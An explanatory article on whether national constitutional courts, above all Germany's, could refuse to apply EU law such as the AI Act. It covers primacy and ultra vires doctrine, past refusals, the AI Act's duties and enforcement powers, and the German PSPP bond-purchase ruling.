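# Can national constitutional courts block European AI rules?

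## Why do some national courts claim the right to refuse EU law?

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, which make some of their laws jointly. Since 2024 these laws have included the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for artificial intelligence throughout the EU. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most member states have a constitutional court, or a supreme court with the same role, that checks national laws against the national constitution. Several of these courts maintain that they may also check EU law and tell their country's authorities not to apply it.

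Courts in five countries have refused to follow EU law. Their cases concerned pensions, age discrimination, bond purchases and the position of judges, not AI, but their reasoning was general. Whether it could apply to an AI rule depends first on what makes EU law binding within a country, and the EU's own court and the national courts start from different premises on that question.

### How EU law takes effect inside a country

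The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it in two founding treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under Article 5 of the first treaty, which sets out this principle of conferral, the states keep any powers they did not give the EU. A national parliament can usually legislate on anything its constitution does not forbid, but the EU's legislators must find a treaty article to support each law they pass.

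Most of those laws take one of two forms. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national statute, under Article 288 of the second treaty, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012). A directive sets a result that each state must reach, but the state chooses how. The directive on working time, EUR-Lex's own example, requires rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each state writes its own law to apply them. Where a directive left the state some choice, a constitutional court can object to the national statute without objecting to the directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so a court that objects to one of its duties will usually have to object to the Act itself.

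Two doctrines of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, give these laws their force within member states. One is direct effect, which the court established in *Van Gend & Loos* (1963), a Dutch importer's challenge to a customs duty. It lets individuals claim rights directly under EU law and enforce them before national courts, according to a briefing for the European Parliament (Mańko, 2023).

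The other principle is primacy, which means that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. In 1962 Italy nationalised its power companies and moved their assets to a new body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies, disputed an electricity bill and told a Milan magistrate that the nationalisation broke the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. The nationalisation law was newer than the treaty, and a newer statute normally overrides an older one. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that this rule could not apply. It reasoned that the states had created a community of unlimited duration with real powers of its own, and had permanently limited their sovereign rights. Law from the treaty was "an independent source of law", and no state could override it with a later national measure, because each had accepted the system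 on condition that the others did.

Six years later the Court of Justice applied this to national constitutions. A Frankfurt trading company had put down a deposit to guarantee that it would use a licence to export 20,000 tonnes of maize meal. It exported only about 11,500 tonnes in time, and the German authority kept about DM 17,000. The Frankfurt administrative court thought the deposit scheme violated economic freedoms in the German constitution, the Basic Law. In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), the Court of Justice answered that only Community law can determine whether a Community act is valid, and that even a conflict with fundamental rights in a national constitution does not affect its validity. The Court added that it would protect such rights itself, as general principles of Community law, and found that the deposit scheme violated none of them.

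Under primacy, a judge who finds that a national rule conflicts with EU law leaves the rule unapplied in that case, as Simon (2021) points out in *Constitutional Identity and Ultra Vires Review in Germany*. The rule does not become void. Primacy is also a judge-made principle. The treaties have no article on it, only Declaration 17, a statement attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 in which the governments recalled the Court of Justice's case law.

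### Who may declare an EU act invalid

National judges apply most EU law, so they need a way to ask what it means. Article 267 of the second treaty, among its *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, lets any national court ask the Court of Justice about the meaning or validity of EU law. A court whose decisions allow no appeal must ask if it needs the answer to decide its case. The reply, called a preliminary ruling, binds the court that asked. In March 2026, the Court of Justice tightened the duty to refer in the Dutch case *Remling*, requiring courts of last instance to give specific reasons when they decline to refer a question, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *National courts of last instance must provide specific reasons* (2026).

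Article 267 does not settle whether a lower court that thinks an EU act unlawful may declare it so and ignore it. The Court of Justice faced that question in *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987). Foto-Frost, a German photographic dealer, had bought binoculars made in East Germany through traders in Denmark and Britain. Customs let them in free of duty but later demanded payment, and the Commission decided that Germany could not waive the debt. The Hamburg finance court thought the Commission was wrong. The Advocate General, an adviser who gives the judges a public opinion before they decide, called the issue one of the thorniest the court had faced. He counted at least ten national decisions that leaned towards letting national judges rule on the validity of EU acts, seven of them without reservation.

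The Court of Justice ruled that a national court may examine an EU act and uphold it, but may not declare it invalid. Its reasons, in the text published by the online archive CVCE, were mostly practical. If courts in different countries disagreed about whether an act was valid, the unity of the legal order would be at risk. The treaty already reserved direct actions for annulment to the Court of Justice, so the Court reasoned that it should decide indirect challenges too. EU institutions can also appear before the Court to defend their acts. The Court left open a possible exception for urgent interim orders.

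Under the *Foto-Frost* rule, a national court that doubts the AI Act's validity must ask the Court of Justice and accept its answer. The disagreement is about the duty to accept the answer. *The Constitutional Boundaries of European Fiscal Federalism* distinguishes "ordinary" supremacy, under which the Court of Justice decides the effect of EU law within the EU's powers, from "absolute" supremacy, under which it also has the final word on where those powers end. National courts mostly accept ordinary supremacy and resist absolute supremacy.

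### The rival premise

Some national courts hold that a treaty has no force inside a country until the constitution permits it and parliament approves it. According to Simon, the German Federal Constitutional Court treats the German act of approval as a bridge between the two legal systems. EU law that crosses the bridge takes priority over German law, but only the EU law that parliament agreed to admit can cross. If an EU institution does something the treaties do not allow, parliament never approved it, so on this view it is not binding in Germany. The constitutional court regards it as its job to identify such cases.

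Riedl (2025), in *National Limits, European Claims*, makes a full case for this position. The treaties change only when member states ratify the change, and ratifications have failed, which is hard to reconcile with the EU having a legal order independent of its members. Article 5 does not let the EU extend its own powers. If the Court of Justice alone decides where those powers end, then only an EU institution polices the EU's limits. Riedl thinks the Court is lenient, and counts four cases in which it has found that EU institutions exceeded their powers. The low count is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, since careful drafting would also produce few such findings.

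Even if EU law owes all its force to national consent, that leaves open what the states consented to. One thing they consented to was Article 267, which sends questions of validity to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The German court itself once read the article this way. In a 1979 decision quoted by Simon, it accepted that the treaty gives the Court of Justice, not national courts, "ultimate authority" over the interpretation of the treaty and the validity of Community acts. The national side's best answer is that parliament cannot hand over what the constitution forbids it to hand over, including the power to decide how much power the EU has. This answer is strong in a country whose constitution sets such a limit, but weaker where judges have had to infer one.

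### Three kinds of review

National courts that accept this premise have developed different tests, and they ask different things of an EU act.

In fundamental rights review, a national court checks an EU act against the rights in its own constitution. If an EU regulation ordered banks to close the account of anyone on a certain list, with no way to contest the listing, a national court might find that this breached its constitution's guarantee of a hearing. The German Constitutional Court claimed this power in 1974, for as long as the Community had no adequate catalogue of rights. It suspended its checks in 1986 because the Court of Justice's protection of rights had become good enough. Farahat and Violante (2025), in *Promoting European Constitutionalism?*, think the 1974 ruling helped push the Court of Justice to take rights more seriously.

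In ultra vires review (Latin for "beyond the powers"), a court checks whether the member states ever gave the EU the power it used. For example, the treaties only let the EU support national education policy, so a court could hold that a regulation fixing the length of the school day in every member state fell outside what the national parliament had approved. It could do so even if the regulation harmed nobody's rights and was a good idea.

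Identity review protects the core of the constitution, which in some countries not even an amendment may remove. *Don't Act Beyond Your Powers* describes the German version as protecting the Basic Law's essential features from damage by transfers of power to the EU. For example, the states might validly give the EU a power over national budgets, and the Commission might use it to write one country's budget without a vote in that country's parliament. The EU would have the power, but a court could still refuse, on the ground that no one had the right to give away parliament's control of public money.

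Farahat and Violante explain that the two newer tests also differ in basis and effect. In identity review, a national court measures an EU act against its own constitution and limits only the act's primacy, while in ultra vires review it interprets the EU treaties and challenges the act's validity. Ultra vires review is more provocative because a constitutional court is the acknowledged expert on its own constitution, but here it contradicts the Court of Justice on treaties that the Court of Justice is supposed to have the authority to interpret.

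### Does anyone have the last word?

The Court of Justice holds that EU law has unconditional primacy over national law. The concept paper for a conference of European judges, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EUnited in Diversity III* (2025), asserts that it is for the Court of Justice "alone" to determine whether EU institutions have kept within their powers. The main reason is reciprocity. A Polish firm accepts a rule because its Spanish competitor has to follow it too, and that assurance disappears if either country's judges can grant an exemption. A state whose constitution conflicts with EU law can instead amend the constitution, negotiate a change to the EU rule or, at the extreme, leave the EU.

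Under the opposite theory, national constitutional supremacy, a country's constitution outranks EU law inside that country and its constitutional court has the final say. Most national courts describe their own position this way. Verfassungsblog's *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (2026), also by Riedl, lists Danish, French, Czech, Polish and Italian rulings to show that rejecting absolute primacy is the norm in Europe, not just in Germany. The drawback of national supremacy is that the same EU act may have different limits in each country.

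Constitutional pluralists try to explain how EU and national law can coexist without a single final authority. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued in the 1990s that the EU and its member states are overlapping legal systems, each with its own valid account of where its authority comes from, and that no higher rule ranks one over the other. He later softened this by placing both under international law. Miguel Poiares Maduro, a Portuguese scholar who became an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, compared the relationship to counterpoint in music, in which separate melodies fit together without one of them leading. He required each court to justify its rulings in terms that courts elsewhere could adopt. Mattias Kumm, a German constitutional theorist, sought principles for deciding when a national judge should give way. Roughly, the judge should apply EU law even when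 it conflicts with the constitution, unless it violates a clear and specific constitutional rule that expresses an essential commitment of the country.

Zdeněk Kühn, a judge of the Czech Constitutional Court, takes a similar view in the Court of Justice of the European Union's volume. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that every legal system rests on one basic norm that judges presuppose. Kühn replies that Europe has two, the treaties for the Court of Justice and the constitution for the Czech court, and that the interaction between the courts determines what the primacy of EU law really means.

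R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech argued in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019) that constitutional pluralism, the theory that no court has the last word, is unstable and useful to autocrats. Governments in Hungary and Poland had filled the constitutional courts with loyal judges. Those courts could then present resistance to EU rules on judicial independence as normal dialogue between courts, and under pluralism nobody could tell them they were wrong.

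In his reply on Verfassungsblog, Riedl proposes procedural safeguards. A national court must first refer its question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. It may refuse to follow the answer only if the Court of Justice has abandoned recognisable legal method, and it may never use the review to dismantle the rule of law. He names a Polish judgment of 2021 and a Hungarian one of 2016 as abuses. These conditions distinguish honest refusals from dishonest ones fairly well, but they are weaker as a restraint because somebody has to rule that a court has broken them. A court captured by its government will not rule against itself, and if the Court of Justice makes the ruling, it has the last word after all. Kelemen and Pech are probably right that such governments can use pluralism to make their refusals sound respectable, but it is less clear that this made much difference to what they did.

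### The refusals so far

For all the theory, national courts have seldom gone as far as refusing. These are the clearest cases.

| Date | Court | What it declined to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2012 | Czech Constitutional Court | A judgment on pension supplements |
| 6 December 2016 | Danish Supreme Court | A judgment on age discrimination at work |
| 5 May 2020 | German Federal Constitutional Court | A judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and the purchase decisions themselves |
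| 8 June 2021 | Romanian Constitutional Court | A judgment on special prosecutors for judges |
| July and October 2021 | Polish Constitutional Tribunal | Court orders about judges, and treaty articles as Luxembourg interprets them |

The Czech case came out of the break-up of Czechoslovakia. Some Czechs who had worked for Slovak employers before the end of 1992 received lower pensions than colleagues with Czech employers, and the Constitutional Court insisted that the state make up the difference. The Supreme Administrative Court disagreed and referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Landtová* (2011) that Czechia could pay a supplement but could not reserve it for Czech nationals. The Constitutional Court responded in January 2012, within about two months of receiving a complaint and without consulting the Court of Justice itself. It held that EU law did not cover these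 pensions, that the Court of Justice had treated Czechoslovakia as if it had always been two states, and that the judgment was therefore ultra vires.

In his account in the Court of Justice of the European Union's volume, Kühn sharply criticizes his own court. In his view, it found an excess of power only because it read EU law differently, and the dispute was really over who interprets the law. The man who brought the complaint turned out to be better off with his Slovak pension, so the Czech authorities owed him nothing.

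Romania's refusal also set its Constitutional Court against other Romanian judges. In May 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Romania could keep a special section of prosecutors for crimes by judges and prosecutors only if there was good reason for it and it did not threaten judicial independence. Romanian judges were to check this. In Decision 390/2021 the Constitutional Court held that they could not, because it had found the section constitutional and ordinary courts had no power to set aside a statute it had upheld. The Court of Justice replied in February 2022 that EU law does not allow this restriction on ordinary courts, and the Romanian parliament abolished the section the following month.

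That makes six rulings by five courts in the six decades since *Costa*, while the Court of Justice now answers several hundred preliminary questions a year. The German ruling was the first in which that court found an act ultra vires, as *The Ultra Vires Ruling* (2020) notes, although it had claimed the power to do so since 1993. The six rulings were mostly directed at judgments and orders of the Court of Justice, and the German one also at decisions of a central bank. None of the six held that the EU had lacked the power to adopt a regulation passed by its legislature, which a direct challenge to the AI Act would require.

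## What do the EU's AI rules require, and who enforces them?

A court that wanted to refuse the AI Act would probably object to one duty, or one way of enforcing it, rather than to the whole Act. The duties start on different dates, and the European Commission enforces some while national authorities enforce others.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The amendment postponed some duties, widened the list of prohibited practices and gave the Commission a larger share of enforcement. The Act also binds companies outside the EU that sell there, so it matters to the American firms that make most of the leading models.

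The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network that a system runs on, and many systems can run on the same model.

### Rules for AI systems

The strictest rules are bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider (the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market) breaks this ban if it designed the system to produce such material, or if such material is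 a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

Other systems are legal but "high-risk", and their providers must meet many conditions. Some are high-risk because of what they do, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the software in a surgical robot. The provider has to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases an outside body carries out this assessment.

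These conditions do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were late, and the July amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

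Transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

### Rules for general-purpose models

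Article 53 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *The AI Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

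Article 55 adds duties for providers of frontier models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), providers must evaluate the model, test it by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. In its August announcement, the Commission said these risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

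A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold.

The threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months, and noted that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the European Commission would not commit to one. The Commission now describes the threshold as under review. It can change the figure itself through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the national governments) objects within three months.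 So the Commission has a large say in which companies carry the heaviest duties, and no national parliament votes on the change.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's answers on its enforcement powers.

### How the Commission enforces the model rules

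The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It has been able to use its formal powers since 2 August 2026. Providers had to comply before then, but the Commission could not fine them.

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical dialogues, discussing a provider's risk assessments with the provider's staff. If that is not enough, the Commission can request documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

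Under Article 92, the AI Office may also evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. It may do so when the information it has received is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines how much access evaluators may have. It can cover closely guarded assets such as the source code, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it, and they can receive every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission may make the provider switch off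 logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. These measures must all be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.

The Commission can then request corrective measures under Article 93. It can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. If a provider offers its own commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

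Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the three powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act only partly requires that sequence. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern, but Article 93 sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate.

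The Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the rules. Article 93 does not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation under two provisions of the Act, one on how evaluations are arranged and one on the procedure for fines, and a provider could argue that neither allows the Commission to give itself a power to block a model.

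Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a requested measure or denied access for an evaluation.

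The procedure resembles that of a competition case. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The provider sees the documents cited against it, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted, but may not show it to their client. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time a court case takes.

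The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The July amendment calls for adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU budget.

### What national authorities do

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which investigates systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU body, oversees the systems that EU institutions use.

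Market surveillance authorities get their investigative powers from Article 74 of the Act and an older EU regulation on product safety checks, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. They can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct a system or take it off the market.

Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other infringements, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The higher figure applies, except for smaller firms. Each member state writes its own penalty rules within these limits, so a constitutional court could strike down a national penalty without affecting the Act. The Commission's fines on model providers involve no national rule to strike down, because they rest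 on EU law alone.

Many states missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for designating their authorities, and the European Commission warned that it could bring infringement proceedings against them. In March 2026 the Commission's official list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 states, according to European Parliament researchers cited by Shadow AI Watch (2026). The list may understate progress, since a state can choose an authority before the Commission has processed the notification. On 6 August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark had still not named its national supervisor, which left people there without a way to complain (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026).

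### What the July 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The new Article 75 gives the Office exclusive authority over these systems and extends the rule to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. If one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot built on it, the Office supervises the chatbot. The Office also has exclusive authority over AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

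The exclusive power covers providers, and it covers deployers (the organisations that use a system) only if they belong to the same group as the provider. An employer that uses another company's chatbot to choose between job applicants still answers to its national authority, and so does a start-up that builds a hiring tool on a model it has licensed. Even where one company made both model and system, the amendment leaves several areas to the states, including critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products, courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or banks. States tend to guard their control over policing and justice closely, so these exceptions probably remove some of the most likely constitutional objections.

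National authorities keep a supporting role. They can ask the Office to look into a suspected infringement, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. The Office must notify the authority in each country concerned before it bans or recalls a system there.

The amendment also lets the Office inspect companies. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its books and data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can impose fines, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. Articles 91 to 93 contain no comparable right to enter a model provider's premises. This gap may matter less than it seems, because a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model is subject to both sets of powers, and the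 amendment allows the Office to use what it finds in an inspection for the purposes of the whole Act.

In countries that require a judge's permission for a search, the Office must apply to a national judge. Under Article 75a, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive and may ask the Office to explain its suspicions, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the case file. Only the EU courts can review whether the inspection decision is lawful, a rule from *Foto-Frost* that is now written into AI legislation. These searches are among the few cases in which the Commission cannot enforce the rules without a national judge.

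### Duties, enforcers and courts

Under the Act, challenges to Commission decisions go to the "Court of Justice of the European Union", the treaties' collective name for the EU courts. A company's case starts in the General Court and can be appealed to the Court of Justice. In the table, "EU courts" means these two courts, in that order. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Challenges to decisions by national authorities go to national courts.

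| Obligation | Enforcer | Applies from | Court that reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems under Article 75 | 2 February 2025 | National courts, or EU courts for AI Office decisions |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Same | 2 December 2026 | Same |
| Transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content | Same | 2 August 2026 (marking by older generators: 2 December 2026) | Same |
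| High-risk uses, such as hiring or credit | Same | 2 December 2027 | Same |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | National authorities | 2 August 2028 | National courts |
| Duties of all general-purpose model providers | Commission, through the AI Office | 2 August 2025 (fines: 2 August 2026; older models: 2 August 2027) | EU courts |
| Extra duties for frontier models | Commission, through the AI Office | Same | EU courts |

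## When does the German Constitutional Court refuse, and what did its PSPP judgment do?

Of the five courts that have refused to follow EU law, only the German Federal Constitutional Court has held that an EU institution other than the Court of Justice went beyond its powers. On 5 May 2020, it ruled that the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro area, had done so. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of mostly government bonds.

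The court sits in Karlsruhe and has 16 judges in two panels of eight called Senates. The Second Senate hears most disputes about the limits of EU power. It spent almost 30 years working out the conditions for a refusal before it used them.

### The ultra vires test

The Constitutional Court's current test comes from a dispute over fixed-term jobs. In February 2003 a car-parts supplier, Honeywell, hired several unemployed people on temporary contracts without a specific reason for the time limit, according to the court's *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice does not transgress* (2010). German law allowed this for workers aged 52 or over. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled in *Mangold* that the law discriminated by age, although Germany's deadline for applying the relevant directive had not yet passed. When one of Honeywell's workers won in the labour courts, the company complained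 to the Constitutional Court that the EU had no power to make the rule in *Mangold*.

Honeywell lost, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010) laid down three conditions for any future refusal:

- The Court of Justice must first have had the opportunity, in a preliminary ruling, to interpret the treaties and rule on the disputed act.
- The EU body must have manifestly breached the limits of its powers.
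- The act must shift power from the member states to the EU in a structurally significant way.

The PSPP ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), defines the last two conditions more precisely. A shift of power is generally structurally significant if the EU could have acted lawfully only after a treaty amendment, which the German parliament would have had to approve. For example, an EU authority would meet this condition if it began to set income tax rates, but not if it miscalculated a customs duty.

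A breach can count as "manifest" even if some lawyers think the act was lawful, and even if the judges need a long and careful interpretation to find it.

If the Court of Justice has upheld the act, the German court must normally accept its reading of the treaties, even when there are weighty arguments against it. The Court of Justice loses this margin of error only if its reading is "not comprehensible" and therefore objectively arbitrary, for example because it has manifestly disregarded the methods of interpretation that European courts share. In that case, its judgment is also ultra vires.

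These conditions looked so strict in 2010 that some lawyers doubted the court would ever find them met. Möllers recalls in *Constitutional Ultra Vires Review of European Acts Only Under Exceptional Circumstances* that observers had been wondering whether the court would again threaten more than it acted. Pechstein thought in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010* that the ruling had eased relations with the Court of Justice, but reported a worry that the German court had turned its review into mere rhetoric. Judge Herbert Landau dissented, arguing that the majority had made the conditions too strict and that *Mangold* was ultra vires.

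### The constitutional core and fundamental rights

Identity review rests on Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which protects some principles from any amendment. They include human dignity, from Article 1, and the Article 20 principles of democracy, the rule of law, the social state and the federal state. Article 23, on EU membership, applies the same limit to transfers of power. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court read Article 23 as allowing Germany to join an "association of sovereign states" in which the member states' citizens supply the democratic legitimacy.

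This sets two limits for the EU. Germany may not give the EU the power to decide its own powers, and the German parliament, the Bundestag, must keep functions of real political weight, above all control of taxes and spending. A breach of either limit need not be manifest, unlike in ultra vires review.

The court used this review in December 2015. Italy had issued a European arrest warrant for a US citizen whom a court in Florence had sentenced to 30 years in prison in his absence, and a German court agreed to hand him over. The Constitutional Court overturned that decision because the lower court had not made sure he could get a proper new hearing in Italy. It treated the rule against punishment without personal guilt as part of human dignity. It added that the EU's own rules on arrest warrants led to the same result, so it did not have to refuse to apply EU law. Farahat and Violante still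 see the case as the court claiming a power to stop EU acts, even where this weakens the trust that member states' courts are supposed to have in each other.

Lawyers call the fundamental-rights cases *Solange* ("as long as"), after the wording of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974). That order arose from the same Frankfurt dispute over maize export licences as *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft*. The court suspended its fundamental-rights review of EU law in 1986. In 2000, in a case about banana imports, it made the review hard to revive by ruling that a complaint is inadmissible unless it shows in detail that EU protection of fundamental rights has generally fallen below the necessary level.

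Two orders of the First Senate in November 2019, known as *Right to be Forgotten I* and *II*, settled which rights the court applies when EU law is involved. In the first, a man convicted of murder in 1982 wanted the magazine *Der Spiegel* to stop people from finding its archived reports by searching for his name online. EU data protection law lets each state set its own rules for the press, so the court applied mainly German fundamental rights, and the man won. In the second, a manager wanted Google to drop a link to a television report about how she had treated an employee. EU law fully determined that question, so the court applied the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which it had previously left to other courts, and she lost.

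A complaint based on German fundamental rights has good prospects only where an EU rule leaves the state some choice. Where it leaves none, the complainant has to rely on the Charter or meet the *Solange* threshold.

### How a voter gets into court

A constitutional complaint must show that German public authority has violated the complainant's own rights. A saver who objects to the ECB's bond purchases struggles to show either, since the ECB is not a German authority and nobody has a constitutional right to a particular interest rate. The court has allowed such complaints under Article 38 of the Basic Law, which gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag.

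*In the Name of the People* (Feichtner 2020) sets out the Court's argument. The right to vote would be worth little if elected representatives had no say over the power that governs voters, so citizens must be able to trace all public authority in Germany back to themselves. EU authority traces back to them through the Bundestag's approval of the treaties, so an EU institution that goes beyond the treaties breaks this connection and undermines the right to vote. The government and the Bundestag have a duty to watch for such breaches and act against them. If they do nothing, voters can bring a complaint against that inaction as a failure of German public authority.

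In the PSPP case, therefore, the judges dismissed as inadmissible every complaint that directly attacked the ECB's decisions or the Court of Justice's judgment. They also dismissed the complaints against the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, because only constitutional bodies such as the government and the Bundestag have a duty to watch over the EU. They could examine the ECB's conduct only as a preliminary question in deciding whether those bodies had done too little.

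Almost any German voter can bring a complaint under Article 38, and one of the PSPP complaints had 1,734 complainants. Feichtner calls the doctrine "explosive stuff" because a single citizen can use it to enforce democracy against an elected government and parliament that have no objection to what the EU did. But the court says Article 38 gives voters no general right to have the lawfulness of majority decisions reviewed. They can complain only about manifest and structurally significant breaches, or about damage to the constitutional core.

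Companies cannot base an ultra vires challenge on the right to vote or human dignity. In *Egenberger*, a 2025 order about church employment, the court held that legal entities have neither, as Mattias Wendel and Sarah Geiger report in Verfassungsblog's *Egenberger* (2025). A company, including an AI developer, can argue that an EU act was ultra vires only if one of its own rights is at stake, such as the freedom to carry on its business.

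### The bond purchases and the *Weiss* ruling

In early 2015, prices in the euro area were falling slightly, while the ECB wanted inflation of just under 2%. In March it set up the PSPP, a programme for buying bonds. Large bond purchases raise bond prices and lower interest rates. The ECB expected cheaper credit to make households and companies spend more, which would push prices up.

Under the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), each national central bank mainly bought its own country's bonds, in proportion to the country's share of the ECB's capital, and could hold at most a third of any issue. By 8 November 2019 the PSPP's purchases totalled €2,088 billion, about four-fifths of a wider programme that also covered private assets, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

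The complainants included the industrialist Heinrich Weiss and the economist Bernd Lucke, who co-founded the party Alternative for Germany and later left it. One of their two main objections was that the ECB was conducting economic policy by making it cheaper for governments to borrow. The treaties give the EU control of monetary policy for the euro area but leave economic policy largely to the member states. Their other objection was that the ECB was financing governments, which Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids central banks to do. In their view, buying the bonds from banks and investors instead of directly from finance ministries only disguised the financing.

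In July 2017 the German court suspended the case and referred it to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018. The Court of Justice classified the programme as monetary policy because its aim was price stability and its means was trading in bonds, which the ECB's statute expressly allows. The ECB had foreseen the effects on government borrowing, but these did not change the classification. Monetary policy always works through interest rates, the court reasoned, and a central bank that had to avoid foreseeable effects on the economy could do nothing about falling prices.

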